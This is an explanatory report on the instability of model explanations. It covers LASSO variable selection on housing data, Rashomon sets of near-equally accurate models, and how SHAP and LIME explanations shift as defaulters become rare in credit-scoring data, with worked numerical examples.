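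Côté and Côté used their procedure for data without dates, so these updates imitated the arrival of more customers from the same population. They do not show what happens when the first sample was biased. In that case, starting from the old model's predictions could preserve its mistakes, particularly for kinds of customers who are still rare in the new data. An insurer that suspects this can train a second model from scratch on the corrected data and compare the two models' curves for each feature.

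## House-price models that predict alike but select different variables

A near-tie at the root of a tree can change every split below it. The list of variables in a linear model can be just as unreliable, as *Machine Learning* (Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017) showed with data on American homes.

They used data on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey to predict the logarithm of a home's value. The predictors were 150 variables, such as the number of rooms, the floor area and the census region, plus 12 indicators of missing answers. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. After training on 10,000 homes, LASSO reached an R² of 43.3% on the other 41,808, compared with 41.7% for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model without a penalty, and 45.5% for a random forest.

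LASSO looks for the coefficients β that minimise

½ × (average squared error) + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

The penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of a coefficient's size, however small the coefficient is. If moving a variable's coefficient away from zero would reduce the error by less than it increases the penalty, the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the model ignores the variable. RIDGE penalises squared coefficients instead, so a tiny coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty and the variable stays in the model.

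To test whether LASSO selects the same variables each time, Mullainathan and Spiess randomly divided the homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a model to each. They used the same λ for every group, the value that had predicted best in an earlier trial on a random tenth of the data, so that differences in tuning could not affect the comparison. The groups had no homes in common, which makes this a harsher test than the cross-validation in Guidotti and Ruggieri's experiment, where any two training sets shared most of their cases.

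R² stayed roughly constant across the ten groups. Each model used fewer than half of the variables, but variables used by one model were often missing from another, and the selections showed few stable patterns. Mullainathan and Spiess published a picture of the selections but no count of the overlap. A blog post, *lasso l1 geometry* (2026), gives numbers for a similar experiment on simulated data with 30 predictors. R² ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 over ten partitions, partly because each test set had only 50 cases. LASSO selected some predictors in all ten runs, others in six to eight, and at least one in none.

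The homes were divided into groups at random, so the division introduced no selection bias. Chance alone changed the explanation, while the quality of the predictions stayed about the same.

In the main comparison, LASSO did not use the number of dining rooms. That does not mean dining rooms have no effect on prices, since LASSO could have selected that variable in another sample. Mullainathan and Spiess mention a more sensitive case, a model of wages in which the weight on race looks like a measure of discrimination. If LASSO gave race no weight, that would not be evidence of fair pay, because another variable, such as the district where people live, might have taken its place.

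### How one variable replaces another

Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the price. All three are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 0.2. LASSO gives weight to a variable only if its covariance with the part of the price the model has not yet explained is above λ.

In one sample, the correlation with price happens to be 0.52 for floor area and 0.48 for rooms. LASSO gives floor area a coefficient of 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. The covariance of rooms with the unexplained part of the price is then 0.48 − 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.192, which is just below 0.2, so rooms get a coefficient of zero. In another sample, the two correlations are swapped, and LASSO uses rooms and drops floor area.

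On new homes, both models have an R² of 21.8%. A model that used both variables, with the same penalty and equal correlations, would reach 22.1%. Swapping the variables therefore leaves R² unchanged, and leaving one out lowers it by 0.3 percentage points. In samples of 200 homes, a gap of 0.04 or more between the two correlations arises by chance about one time in seven. Such a gap is much rarer with 5,000 homes, but the housing data had 150 variables and therefore many more pairs and groups that could replace one another.

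Ordinary least squares would keep both variables and give their coefficients large standard errors, which would show that the data can't separate the two effects. LASSO's output doesn't include standard errors, and they are hard to add afterwards because they have to account for how the variables were selected as well as how the coefficients were estimated.

The coefficient of the variable that remains is misleading too. With the full population and no penalty, each variable in the example would have a coefficient of 0.26. LASSO gives one a coefficient of 0.32 and the other 0. The remaining coefficient is larger, even though the penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, because it includes part of the dropped variable's effect.

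### Theorems about sparse models

Mullainathan and Spiess chose λ to predict well, as most analysts do. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, proved that this choice is generally wrong for finding the true variables. Their main result assumes that the outcome is a linear function of only some of the variables, plus noise, and that the variables are uncorrelated. If λ minimises prediction error, the probability that LASSO selects exactly the true variables stays below a constant less than one, however large the sample is. They also proved the same result for two correlated variables.

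LASSO subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, so a penalty large enough to remove all the irrelevant variables would shrink the real effects too much. The best predictions come from a smaller penalty that leaves some irrelevant variables in the model. For example, suppose that one of ten uncorrelated variables has a strong effect and the other nine have none. The penalty with the lowest expected prediction error sets a coefficient to zero if its unpenalised estimate is within about 1.14 standard errors of zero. This removes any given irrelevant variable 75% of the time, but all nine only 7% of the time. More data does not improve these rates, because the best penalty shrinks in proportion to the standard errors.

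In this setting, LASSO selects the variable with the real effect but also selects irrelevant ones, so the theorem does not explain why a variable with a strong effect might be left out of the model. It also does not establish whether a larger penalty could select the true set of variables with some loss of predictive accuracy.

A larger penalty can select the true variables if the data meet what Zhao and Yu (2006) called the irrepresentable condition. An analyst who knew the true variables could check it by predicting each irrelevant variable from the relevant ones with a linear regression, multiplying each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant variable's true effect, and adding up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable. An irrelevant variable that has a correlation of 0.85 with a single relevant variable passes. One that has a correlation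 of only 0.6 with each of two relevant variables fails if those two are uncorrelated and both raise the price, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Mullainathan and Spiess think the condition is unrealistic for house prices.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) develops the theorem from *Robust Regression and Lasso* that a sparse algorithm cannot be uniformly stable. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing one training case changes the loss on any possible case by an amount that shrinks to zero as the training set grows, whatever the data are. Sparse here means that the algorithm never gives weight to both of two identical variables. The theorem also requires a mild condition on how the algorithm ranks solutions.

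The idea behind the proof can be illustrated with a dataset that records floor area twice, once from the owner and once from a surveyor. The two figures are identical for 10,000 homes, and a sparse algorithm uses one column, say the owner's. If we add one home where the owner's figure is wrong and the surveyor's is right, switching to the surveyor's column improves the fit for that home without worsening it for the others, so the algorithm switches. This one home in 10,001 completely changes the explanation, and it also changes the prediction for any home where the two columns differ.

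The theorem gives no estimate of how often LASSO changes its selection on real data. It is consistent with the steady R² in the housing experiment, which is an average over many homes. RIDGE is uniformly stable and would divide the weight between the two columns, but its explanation of a house price would involve all 150 variables.

### From ten models to the Rashomon set

The ten LASSO models are only a few of the many that predict about equally well. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, pointed out that, of the roughly 140,000 regressions that use five variables out of 30, many usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this abundance of different but similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect.

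Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, write the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = {f : obj(f) ≤ obj(best) + ε}

Here obj(f) is the sum of loss and complexity penalty from the first section, and "best" is the model with the lowest sum. The tolerance ε usually corresponds to a drop of 1 to 3 percentage points in accuracy. The set depends on ε and on which kinds of model the analyst considers, so any statement about "all good models" depends on those choices too.

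The set supports more careful conclusions than a single model does. If every model in it uses floor area, no model of that kind can predict nearly as well without it. If some models leave floor area out, it is replaceable but not necessarily irrelevant.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that predict about equally well, tend to grow as a dataset becomes noisier. In the housing data, even the best method left more than half of the variation in prices unexplained, so a large set is likely.

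### Credit scores from a known formula

With real house prices nobody knows the true relationship. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, avoided this problem by simulating 10,000 credit scores from a formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

The four features were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, with history running from 0 to 50, inquiries from 0 to 10, delinquencies from 0 to 24 and utilization from 0 to 1. Li then trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each.

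The correct values come from the first section's rule for linear models, weight × (value − mean). When a feature is spread evenly over a range, its average distance from the mean is a quarter of the range, so the average size of the credit for history is 2.5 × 50/4 = 31.25 points.

| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
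|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

The support vector machine and the convolutional network rank delinquencies above utilization, while the true formula and the other three models reverse that order. But the true values of these two features differ by only one point. All five models rank inquiries first and history second, so a lender would name the same two most important features overall whichever model it used. The sizes of the importance values are less reliable. For example, the convolutional network overstates history by 13%.

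Li concludes that we cannot determine from finite data which explanation is true. These data illustrate that poorly because the formula contains no noise. Ordinary least squares would recover the coefficients exactly and predict every score without error, which would be a good reason to prefer its explanation to the other five. The SHAP values differ here because flexible models fit a straight line imperfectly. House prices are a harder problem because they are noisy, their predictors are correlated, and no model comes close to zero error.

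### Moving cases to where a simple model errs

Li also proved that a simplified model can look as good as the model it simplifies and then do much worse after the population changes. The theorem compares a true model W with a simpler model E that follows from an explanation, such as a surrogate model. Let g be the loss of E minus the loss of W on a given case. The theorem makes three assumptions:

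- Every loss lies between 0 and some maximum B.
- In the original population P, the average losses of E and W differ by at most ε₀, so the average of g is at least −ε₀.
- There is a region A, meaning a certain kind of case, where the average of g is at least δ.

Now change the population so that a share λ of cases comes from region A and the rest from P as before. (This λ has nothing to do with LASSO's penalty.) The average of g in the new population is

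(1 − λ) × E_P[g] + λ × E[g | A] ≥ −(1 − λ)ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀

A lender uses a surrogate whose error rate matches the original model's except on self-employed applicants, who make up 2% of the total. For them, its error rate is 40 percentage points higher. The overall gap is 2% of 40 points, or 0.8 points, which may go unnoticed. The lender then advertises to self-employed people, with λ = 0.1, so their share rises to 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%. If ε₀ is 1 point, the theorem implies that the surrogate's error rate must be at least 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3 points higher than the original model's. The actual gap is 11.8% of 40 points, or 4.7 points.

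The shift deliberately moves cases into region A, which is defined as the region where the simple model does badly. Moving cases to other regions would narrow the gap. If δ is no larger than ε₀, the bound is never above zero, so the theorem has no practical force. The theorem therefore shows what can happen, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary change in the population.

The proof shows that the shift changes the true model's average loss by at most λB, which is a weaker claim than Li's summary that the shift leaves the true model unchanged. In the lending example B is 1, so the true model's error rate could rise by up to 10 points, more than three times the gap that the theorem guarantees.

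The same inequality holds for any two models with similar average losses if one of them is worse in some region, whether or not W is true or E comes from an explanation. For example, a LASSO model that relies on floor area and another that relies on the number of rooms may predict equally well until homes with many small rooms become common. People who care only about predictions therefore have a reason to ask which variables a model uses.

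Li uses "fidelity" to mean how close an explanation is to the true relationships in the data, which is called validity here. Another of Li's theorems states that higher fidelity in this sense leads to better predictions. To illustrate it, Li asked GPT-4o to predict the simulated credit scores. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 5.97 points without an explanation and 0.81 points with the true explanation in the prompt. This improvement is expected, since the true explanation gave GPT-4o the formula. The experiment has no bearing on fidelity in the usual sense, which is how accurately an explanation describes a model, because an explanation can describe a bad model perfectly and pass on its mistakes.

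### A stable set and an unstable choice

Hsu and colleagues prove a more reassuring result about the Rashomon set as a whole. They measure the size of a covariate shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most ε²/8, every model whose loss is within ε/2 of the best loss before the shift is within ε of the best loss afterwards.

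The limit of ε²/8 on the divergence comes from a standard inequality. Within that limit, the shift moves at most ε/4 of the probability, so no model's average loss can change by more than ε/4. At worst, a good model's loss rises by ε/4 while the best possible loss falls by ε/4, so the gap between them grows by at most ε/2.

At ordinary tolerances the guarantee covers only very small shifts. If ε is 0.02, the divergence can be at most 0.00005, which limits the shift to moving half a percent of the probability. In the lending example, the share of self-employed applicants could rise from 2% to about 2.14%, while the shift in Li's theorem raised it to 11.8%. The two theorems are compatible because they apply to shifts of very different sizes. The guarantee is also relative to the best available model, so the whole set may become less accurate if the new cases are harder to predict.

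Hsu and colleagues prove a similar result for changes to the training data. If two datasets of n cases differ in at most K of them, every model in one dataset's Rashomon set is also in the other's after the tolerance widens by 2K/n. This holds because changing K cases can alter any model's error rate by at most K/n. In experiments on four datasets, the sets were nearly identical after the researchers changed 2% of the cases, and more than 80% of the models remained in the set after a change of 6%. For a 6% change, the theorem allows the tolerance to widen by 12 percentage points, so the experiments are more encouraging than the proof.

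Larger changes to the data can greatly alter the size of the Rashomon set. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a dataset of 124 cases. Each sample had 124 cases drawn with replacement, so it left out about 37% of the original cases and repeated others. The number of models in the Rashomon set ranged from ten to more than 10,000 across the samples. This is consistent with Hsu and colleagues' guarantee, which becomes meaningless for changes this large because replacing 37% of the cases would widen the tolerance by 74 percentage points.

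An ordinary algorithm returns only the best model in the Rashomon set, so a tiny difference in the data can alter which model it returns, even if the set hardly changes. In the two-feature example from the first section, tree A is 80% accurate and tree B 79%. With samples of 1,000 cases and a tolerance of three percentage points, both trees belong to the set about 85% of the time, but the algorithm picks B in about 29% of samples. A customer who asks for the reason behind a decision may therefore get an explanation based on A one year and B the next, although an auditor who looks at the set will usually see both trees.

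Hsu and colleagues suggest that if monitoring reveals a region where the current model does badly, an institution can switch, without retraining, to another model in the set that does better there. That would be a sensible response to the kind of shift Li describes, but it would also change the explanation customers receive.

They also say that single sparse models are stable, citing a theorem about regularisation. But that theorem applies to penalties like RIDGE's, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that the same guarantee cannot hold for LASSO.

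### Different explanations from the same data

Neural networks trained on the same data can still end up with different explanations, because training is partly random. Apicella and colleagues examined which source of randomness matters most, comparing the network's random starting weights, the order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting.

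For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that respect, and then another 100 in which all three sources varied. They repeated this with four batch sizes (the number of cases the network processes before each update) on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each group of 100, they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small tolerance of the best, and compared pairs that gave the same case the same class. For each pair, they measured the share of the most important features, for instance the top 10%, that the two networks had in common. The four feature attribution methods they used gave consistent results.

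On the tabular data, varying the starting weights changed the attributions more than varying the order of cases or dropout. Varying all three together had about the same effect as varying the starting weights alone. On images, the differences between the three sources were much smaller. This may be due to the images or to the networks, because the tabular data were all tested with a simple network and the images with a convolutional one.

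The number of good models did not predict how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, because accuracy varied more. But those networks differed most in their predictions and attributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the networks had almost the same accuracy, about 86%, but for up to half of the test images, at least two of them predicted different classes. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so this figure overstates how often a typical pair disagrees.

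An analyst can reproduce an explanation by recording the random seeds for all three sources, but that explanation is still an arbitrary choice among many. Apicella and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting their average attributions together with the spread. In a study of biased data, that spread is another baseline, alongside randomly removing equal numbers of cases.

### Explaining many models at once

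The simplest way to explain many linear models is to count how often each variable appears. *lasso l1 geometry* recommends refitting LASSO on many random splits and keeping the predictors that it selects in at least 70% to 80% of them. This removes variables selected by chance, but it can also remove important ones. If LASSO selects floor area in half of the runs and number of rooms in the other half, neither reaches the threshold, and the final list has no measure of a home's size.

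Donnelly and colleagues developed a more thorough method, the Rashomon importance distribution. The analyst draws many bootstrap samples and finds the whole Rashomon set for each. For every model in a set, the analyst computes the importance of a variable, for example by how much worse the model predicts after a random shuffle of that variable's values. For any level k, the distribution is

RID(k) = average over the samples of (share of models in the set whose importance for the variable is at most k)

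The method weights every sample equally, however many good models it produces. Suppose one sample gives ten good models, five of which ignore a variable, and another gives 10,000, of which 1,000 ignore it. The shares are 50% and 10%, which the method averages to 30%. Pooling all the models would give about 10%, because nearly all of them come from the second sample.

The Rashomon set for a single sample can be misleading. Donnelly and colleagues found that one variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models in one bootstrap sample, so some of them did not need it. In another sample it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model needs it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the importance distribution because it accounts for variation across both models and samples.

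In simulations where the true order of variable importance was known, the method recovered it in complex cases where other methods failed. Donnelly and colleagues then used the method on human T cells to find genes that help predict the amount of HIV. The method identified LINC00486, which researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV. This result is a lead for laboratory work, since the method measures predictive importance, not causation.

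Using the method to draw conclusions about the real world requires assuming that if the models in the Rashomon set have losses close to those of the true process, their variable importances are also close to the true ones. Donnelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic for several kinds of model, including linear ones. The assumption fails if two variables are exact copies, because models can divide the weight between them in any way without changing the loss. With close substitutes such as floor area and number of rooms, the losses may have to be extremely close to those of the true process before the importances are close too.

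Li's proof that a set of valid plain-language explanations exists relies on a similar assumption, that a badly wrong explanation cannot lead to a nearly optimal model. In Li's system, a language model writes explanations from different subsets of the features, uses them to predict, and revises them after errors. Li reports better predictions than existing methods for customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a video platform. But correlated house-price variables cast doubt on the assumption, because a model that replaces the right variable with a close substitute can predict almost as well.

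These methods are also hard to use in practice, because finding a complete Rashomon set is difficult for all but simple kinds of model. When Donnelly and colleagues wrote their paper, sparse decision trees were the only nonlinear models for which software could find the complete set, and their method has to find a new one for every bootstrap sample. For neural networks, analysts can use only the good models that their own training runs produce.

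An institution that publishes the models themselves may also put privacy at risk, because the variety that informs an auditor can help an attacker reconstruct the training data. Hsu and colleagues gave a reconstruction attack up to 200 decision trees from a Rashomon set trained on 100 cases. The attack recovered the training data more accurately when it had more trees and when those trees differed more from one another.

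A distribution of importance also does little to help someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. The bank used one model to decide, so the reason has to come from that model. The bank can still use the distribution to check whether most other good models rely on the same features.

Averaging does not remove selection bias either. In the two-feature example, if data collection loses half of the cases where only tree A is right, every bootstrap sample will also have too few of them. In the remaining data, tree B leads by eight percentage points. With a tolerance of three points, tree A drops out of the Rashomon set, although it is the better tree for the full population. Given enough data, the result would be, with almost no spread, that good models use feature B and ignore feature A.

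## Credit-scoring explanations when defaulters are scarce

In the two-feature example in the first section, the distortion in the data increased step by step. An analyst can run the same kind of test on real credit data, where most borrowers repay, by progressively leaving out defaulters to make them even rarer.

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, made data on British residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 progressively more imbalanced. Both SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as defaulters became rarer. Results were similar on two public credit datasets.

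*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended the test to four public datasets and eight classifiers. Four were standard versions of XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The other four were the same models trained to reduce the lender's financial losses instead of prediction errors.

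In three of these four, each borrower adds the following amount to the training loss:

y × (1 − s) × 0.75 × loan + (1 − y) × s × R

Here y is 1 for a defaulter and 0 for anyone else, s is the model's score between 0 and 1, and R is the cost of refusing a good customer. R is the lost profit on the loan, adjusted for what the lender expects to gain or lose by lending the money to an average applicant instead. The factor 0.75 is the share of a loan that the lender loses in a default. If two defaulters both score 0.4, the one who borrowed 40,000 adds 18,000 to the loss and the one who borrowed 2,000 adds 900. The fourth, the random forest, instead uses the costs to choose its splits.

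### Twenty-five retrainings at each default rate

For each dataset, Ballegeer and colleagues set aside 300 applicants with the natural default rate. They resampled the rest into 25 training sets at each of eight default rates between 1% and 30%. They then retrained every classifier on each training set and computed SHAP and LIME explanations for the same 300 applicants. All training sets from one dataset had the same size, so the number of cases could not have caused differences in results between default rates, whereas it could have in Guidotti and Ruggieri's rebalancing experiment.

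The sample size is the largest that the available defaulters allow at a 30% default rate. The approximate numbers in the table follow from that rule.

| Dataset | Natural default rate | Size of each training set | Defaulters at 1% | Defaulters at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.74% | 25,300 | 250 | 7,600 |
| VUB Credit Scoring | 16.95% | 10,400 | 100 | 3,100 |
| Home Equity | 19.95% | 3,800 | 38 | 1,130 |
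| South German Credit | 30% | 700 | 7 | 210 |

At a 30% default rate, all 25 training sets contain the same defaulters. At 1%, each contains only a thirtieth of them, so any two sets have few defaulters in common. Explanations could therefore become less stable at low rates both because each model learns from fewer defaulters and because successive models learn from different ones. South German Credit is the extreme case. At 30%, its training sets all contain the same 700 people if nobody appears twice, while at 1% each set needs 693 good payers and only 490 are available, so some must be repeated.

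A cleaner test would keep the overlap constant, for example by drawing each training set from a separate part of a large dataset. The problem does not affect comparisons between ordinary and cost-trained models at the same default rate.

### Two measures of stability

The coefficient of variation measures how much the importance values change. For each feature, the analyst divides the standard deviation of its importance across the retrained models by its mean importance, then averages over the P features:

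CoV = (1/P) Σₚ σₚ/μₚ

Sequential rank agreement measures how much the order of the features changes. The analyst ranks the features in each run, computes the variance of each feature's ranks, and averages the variances:

SRA(d) = (1/|S(d)|) Σ Var(ranks of p), summed over the features p in S(d)

S(d) is the set of features that reach the top d in at least one run, so reshuffling at the bottom of the list doesn't affect the result. Despite the name, a higher value means less agreement, and 0 means the rankings are identical. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of features twice, but its worked example uses the plain average, as does this report.

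That example has five features and three runs. The table adds the coefficient of variation for the same numbers.

| Feature | Importance in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Coefficient of variation | Ranks | Variance of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.21, 0.36 | 0.35 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.84, 0.22, 0.28 | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.55, 0.33, 0.89 | 0.48 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.93, 0.65, 0.77 | 0.18 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.33 |
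| E | 0.12, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.09 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

The average coefficient of variation is 0.37. At depth 1, only C and D count, because no other feature ranks first, and the sequential rank agreement is (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67. At depth 2, B also counts and the value rises to 0.78. At depth 5, all the features count and the value falls to 0.53. If the rankings were random, the average at full depth would be 2 with five features and about 33 with 20, so values from datasets with different numbers of features are not comparable. Ballegeer and colleagues used a depth of 10.

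The coefficient of variation exaggerates small changes in features with importance near zero, because it divides by the mean. Suppose the example had a sixth feature with importances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006. No applicant would notice these changes, but the feature's coefficient of variation would be 0.88, higher than B's, and would raise the average from 0.37 to 0.46. The sequential rank agreement at full depth would improve from 0.53 to 0.44, because the sixth feature always ranks last.

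The coefficient of variation can distort a study of rare defaulters. If only one of 25 retrained models uses a certain feature, that feature's coefficient is 5, however small its importance in that model. With few defaulters to learn from, models may well pick up more such features by chance, which raises the coefficient even if the main reasons for a decision stay the same. The coefficient is also unreliable when a feature raises an applicant's risk in half of the runs and lowers it in the other half. The explanation really has changed, but the coefficient depends mostly on how nearly the two halves cancel out. It is safer to report both measures, as Ballegeer and colleagues did.

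### What happened as defaulters became rarer

Both SHAP and LIME importance values became less stable as the default rate fell, especially at 1% and 3%. The cost-trained models had higher coefficients of variation than the ordinary ones at every default rate on all four datasets, and their stability fell more steeply. The researchers averaged over the four kinds of model in each group, so this pattern may not hold for every kind.

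The reported p-values, below 0.001 for the difference between the two groups, make the result look more certain than it is. The same 25 retrained models produced the explanations for all 300 applicants, so the applicants are not independent observations. The consistency of the result across four datasets is more convincing.

The rank measure mostly showed the same pattern, with exceptions. On VUB Credit Scoring and South German Credit, SHAP rankings did not become steadily less stable as defaulters became rarer. On South German Credit, the cost-trained models' LIME rankings were also not clearly less stable than the ordinary models' at every rate.

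In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, which has a natural default rate of 6.74%, the importance values became less stable again when the researchers raised the rate to 25% or more, even though this made the classes more balanced. One possible cause is that each training set at 30% included only about a sixth of the good payers, compared with about a quarter at 1%. A shortage of defaulters cannot be the cause, since every training set at 30% contained all of them.

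Lenders often rebalance their data to improve predictions, but balancing can also change how a model behaves. *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Stando, Cavus and Biecek, 2024) uses explanation tools to compare models before and after balancing. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that, on credit, customer churn and staff turnover data, balancing with SMOTE affected how much explanations changed in response to small errors added to a person's record, such as an income wrong by a few percent. That test changes the input to a fixed model, so it does not show what would happen after retraining.

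### Why a few defaulters matter so much

Suppose 40% of defaulters and 20% of good payers have missed a payment before. A training set with seven defaulters will include at most one who missed a payment about 16% of the time. In those samples, missed payments are less common among defaulters than among good payers, and a model could learn that they lower the risk. With 210 defaulters, this practically never happens. The other 693 people in the small training set are good payers, so they don't help estimate how common missed payments are among defaulters.

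A credit-scoring classifier has to separate defaulters from borrowers who repay, so when defaulters are scarce, the few in the training data largely determine where the boundary lies. If the model is retrained with different defaulters, the boundary moves, and a faithful explanation has to change too. SHAP and LIME may therefore be working correctly even when their explanations differ between the two models.

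Loan-specific costs make the problem worse because they give some defaulters more weight than others. Statisticians often summarise unequal weights by an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If nine defaulters borrowed 10,000 each and a tenth borrowed 90,000, the effective sample size is 3.6. The tenth borrower accounts for half of the weight, so the explanation may depend heavily on whether that person is in the training set. Ballegeer and colleagues found such high-cost outliers in their data and suggest that the costs obscure the relationship between features and default. They propose testing this on simulated data with controlled costs.

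The cost-based loss may also reduce stability more directly. It is a linear function of the score s, so the expected loss for any applicant is lowest at a score of 0 or 1. Suppose a default on a loan of 10,000 costs 7,500 and refusing a good customer costs 1,500. The ideal score is then 0 if the applicant's risk of default is below 16.7% and 1 if it is above. If a new training set moves the estimated risk from 16% to 18%, an ordinary model's score rises by 0.02, while a perfectly cost-trained model's score jumps from 0 to 1. The SHAP credits add up to the score's difference from the average, so they must change sharply too.

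The Brier scores are consistent with this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Ordinary XGBoost scored 0.102 and the cost-trained version scored 0.202, while a model that gives everyone the average default rate would score 0.143. The cost-trained random forest, which does not minimise this loss, scored 0.117, almost the same as the ordinary forest's 0.115. If extreme scores are a main cause of the instability, the cost-trained forest should also have more stable explanations than the other cost-trained models.

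In an August 2025 talk, Ballegeer and colleagues concluded that current cost-trained classifiers will fail to meet regulatory standards for explanations. Their experiment does not establish this, because it compared the models only with one another and not with a legal threshold. It is also uncertain how much a lender would gain by accepting less stable explanations. Cost-trained XGBoost did much better on expected cost, the measure it was trained to minimise. Its savings score, which compares the cost of the lender's decisions with the cost of approving everyone or refusing everyone, whichever is cheaper, was 0.491, against 0.475 for ordinary XGBoost. The differences in savings among the eight classifiers were not statistically significant.

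### Accuracy and explanations at the same default rate

These results do not show whether explanations deteriorate faster than accuracy. Ballegeer and colleagues report average AUCs from 0.750 to 0.837, but these come from cross-validation on the original data, not the resampled training sets. With only one value per classifier, there is no trend in accuracy to compare with the trend in stability. The results that Chen and colleagues summarise also cover only stability.

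In a medical study with a similar design, *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) predicted lung cancer from British general practice records. About 0.6% of the almost 1.4 million patients had the disease. The researchers trained XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network on samples of equal size, varying the share of cancer patients from 50% down to the natural rate. They tested every model on the same balanced set of 3,364 patients and generated explanations for the same 100 patients.

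They compared each model's ten most important features with those of the model trained on balanced data, using the Jaccard coefficient and rank agreement. Rank agreement is the number of features in the same position in both lists, divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists.

The AUCs of all models lay between 0.61 and 0.73. For XGBoost and the neural network, the AUC began to fall when the share of cancer patients reached 5%, while the random forest's stayed high at every level. The explanations moved steadily away from those of the balanced model as cancer patients became rarer. At the natural rate, rank agreement was below 10% for all three models, even the random forest, whose ability to rank patients by risk had changed little.

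Rank agreement exaggerates some changes, though. If a new feature enters the top ten in first place and moves the others down one place, nine of the ten old features remain and the Jaccard coefficient is 82%, but rank agreement is zero. The comparison also lacks a baseline for chance variation, such as the agreement between two balanced models trained on different samples.

It is also unclear whether the balanced model's explanation is better, since its training data makes cancer look more common than it is. Part of the change is only a change in scale. When the disease is rare, a model predicts low probabilities, and SHAP credits shrink because they add up to smaller differences from the average prediction. For one patient, the credit for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, but smoking only dropped from second to third place.

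The way predictions varied with age is better evidence. Lung cancer becomes much more common between the ages of 40 and 79. XGBoost's predicted risk rose with age when it was trained on balanced data, but rose and fell erratically when it was trained on data with the natural cancer rate. The random forest's predicted risk mostly rose in both cases. For XGBoost, imbalance made the explanation less valid, as well as less consistent with another model's.

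### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An explanation that stays the same after retraining may still describe the model well for most applicants and badly for a minority. For example, if a surrogate model matches the original for 96% of a group that makes up 90% of applicants, and for 80% of everyone else, its average fidelity is 94.4%. That average doesn't show that the surrogate disagrees with the original model for one in five members of the smaller group.

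Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured gaps in explanation fidelity between groups for models predicting income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They used LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate model that imitate the original across the whole dataset. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race. In the groups where it was lowest, it was up to 21% below the overall average.

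They also proved that such gaps can mislead anyone using an explanation to check a model for discrimination. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, an approval gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate approves 58% of men and 50% of women, a gap of only eight points. The surrogate's average error is −2 points for men and +10 for women, and the difference between these errors is the 12 points by which it understates the gap. Because opposite errors within a group cancel out, a surrogate could show the right approval gap and still be wrong about many individual women.

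The smaller group may simply have too few cases. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* with simulated data, mainly using LIME. In one experiment, they varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% but kept the relation between features and outcome the same for everyone. In another, they created covariate shift by removing all members of the disadvantaged group whose value on one feature was below a threshold. They raised the threshold until the remaining training data covered only 20% of the range in the test data. In both experiments, half of the test cases came from the disadvantaged group and covered the full range.

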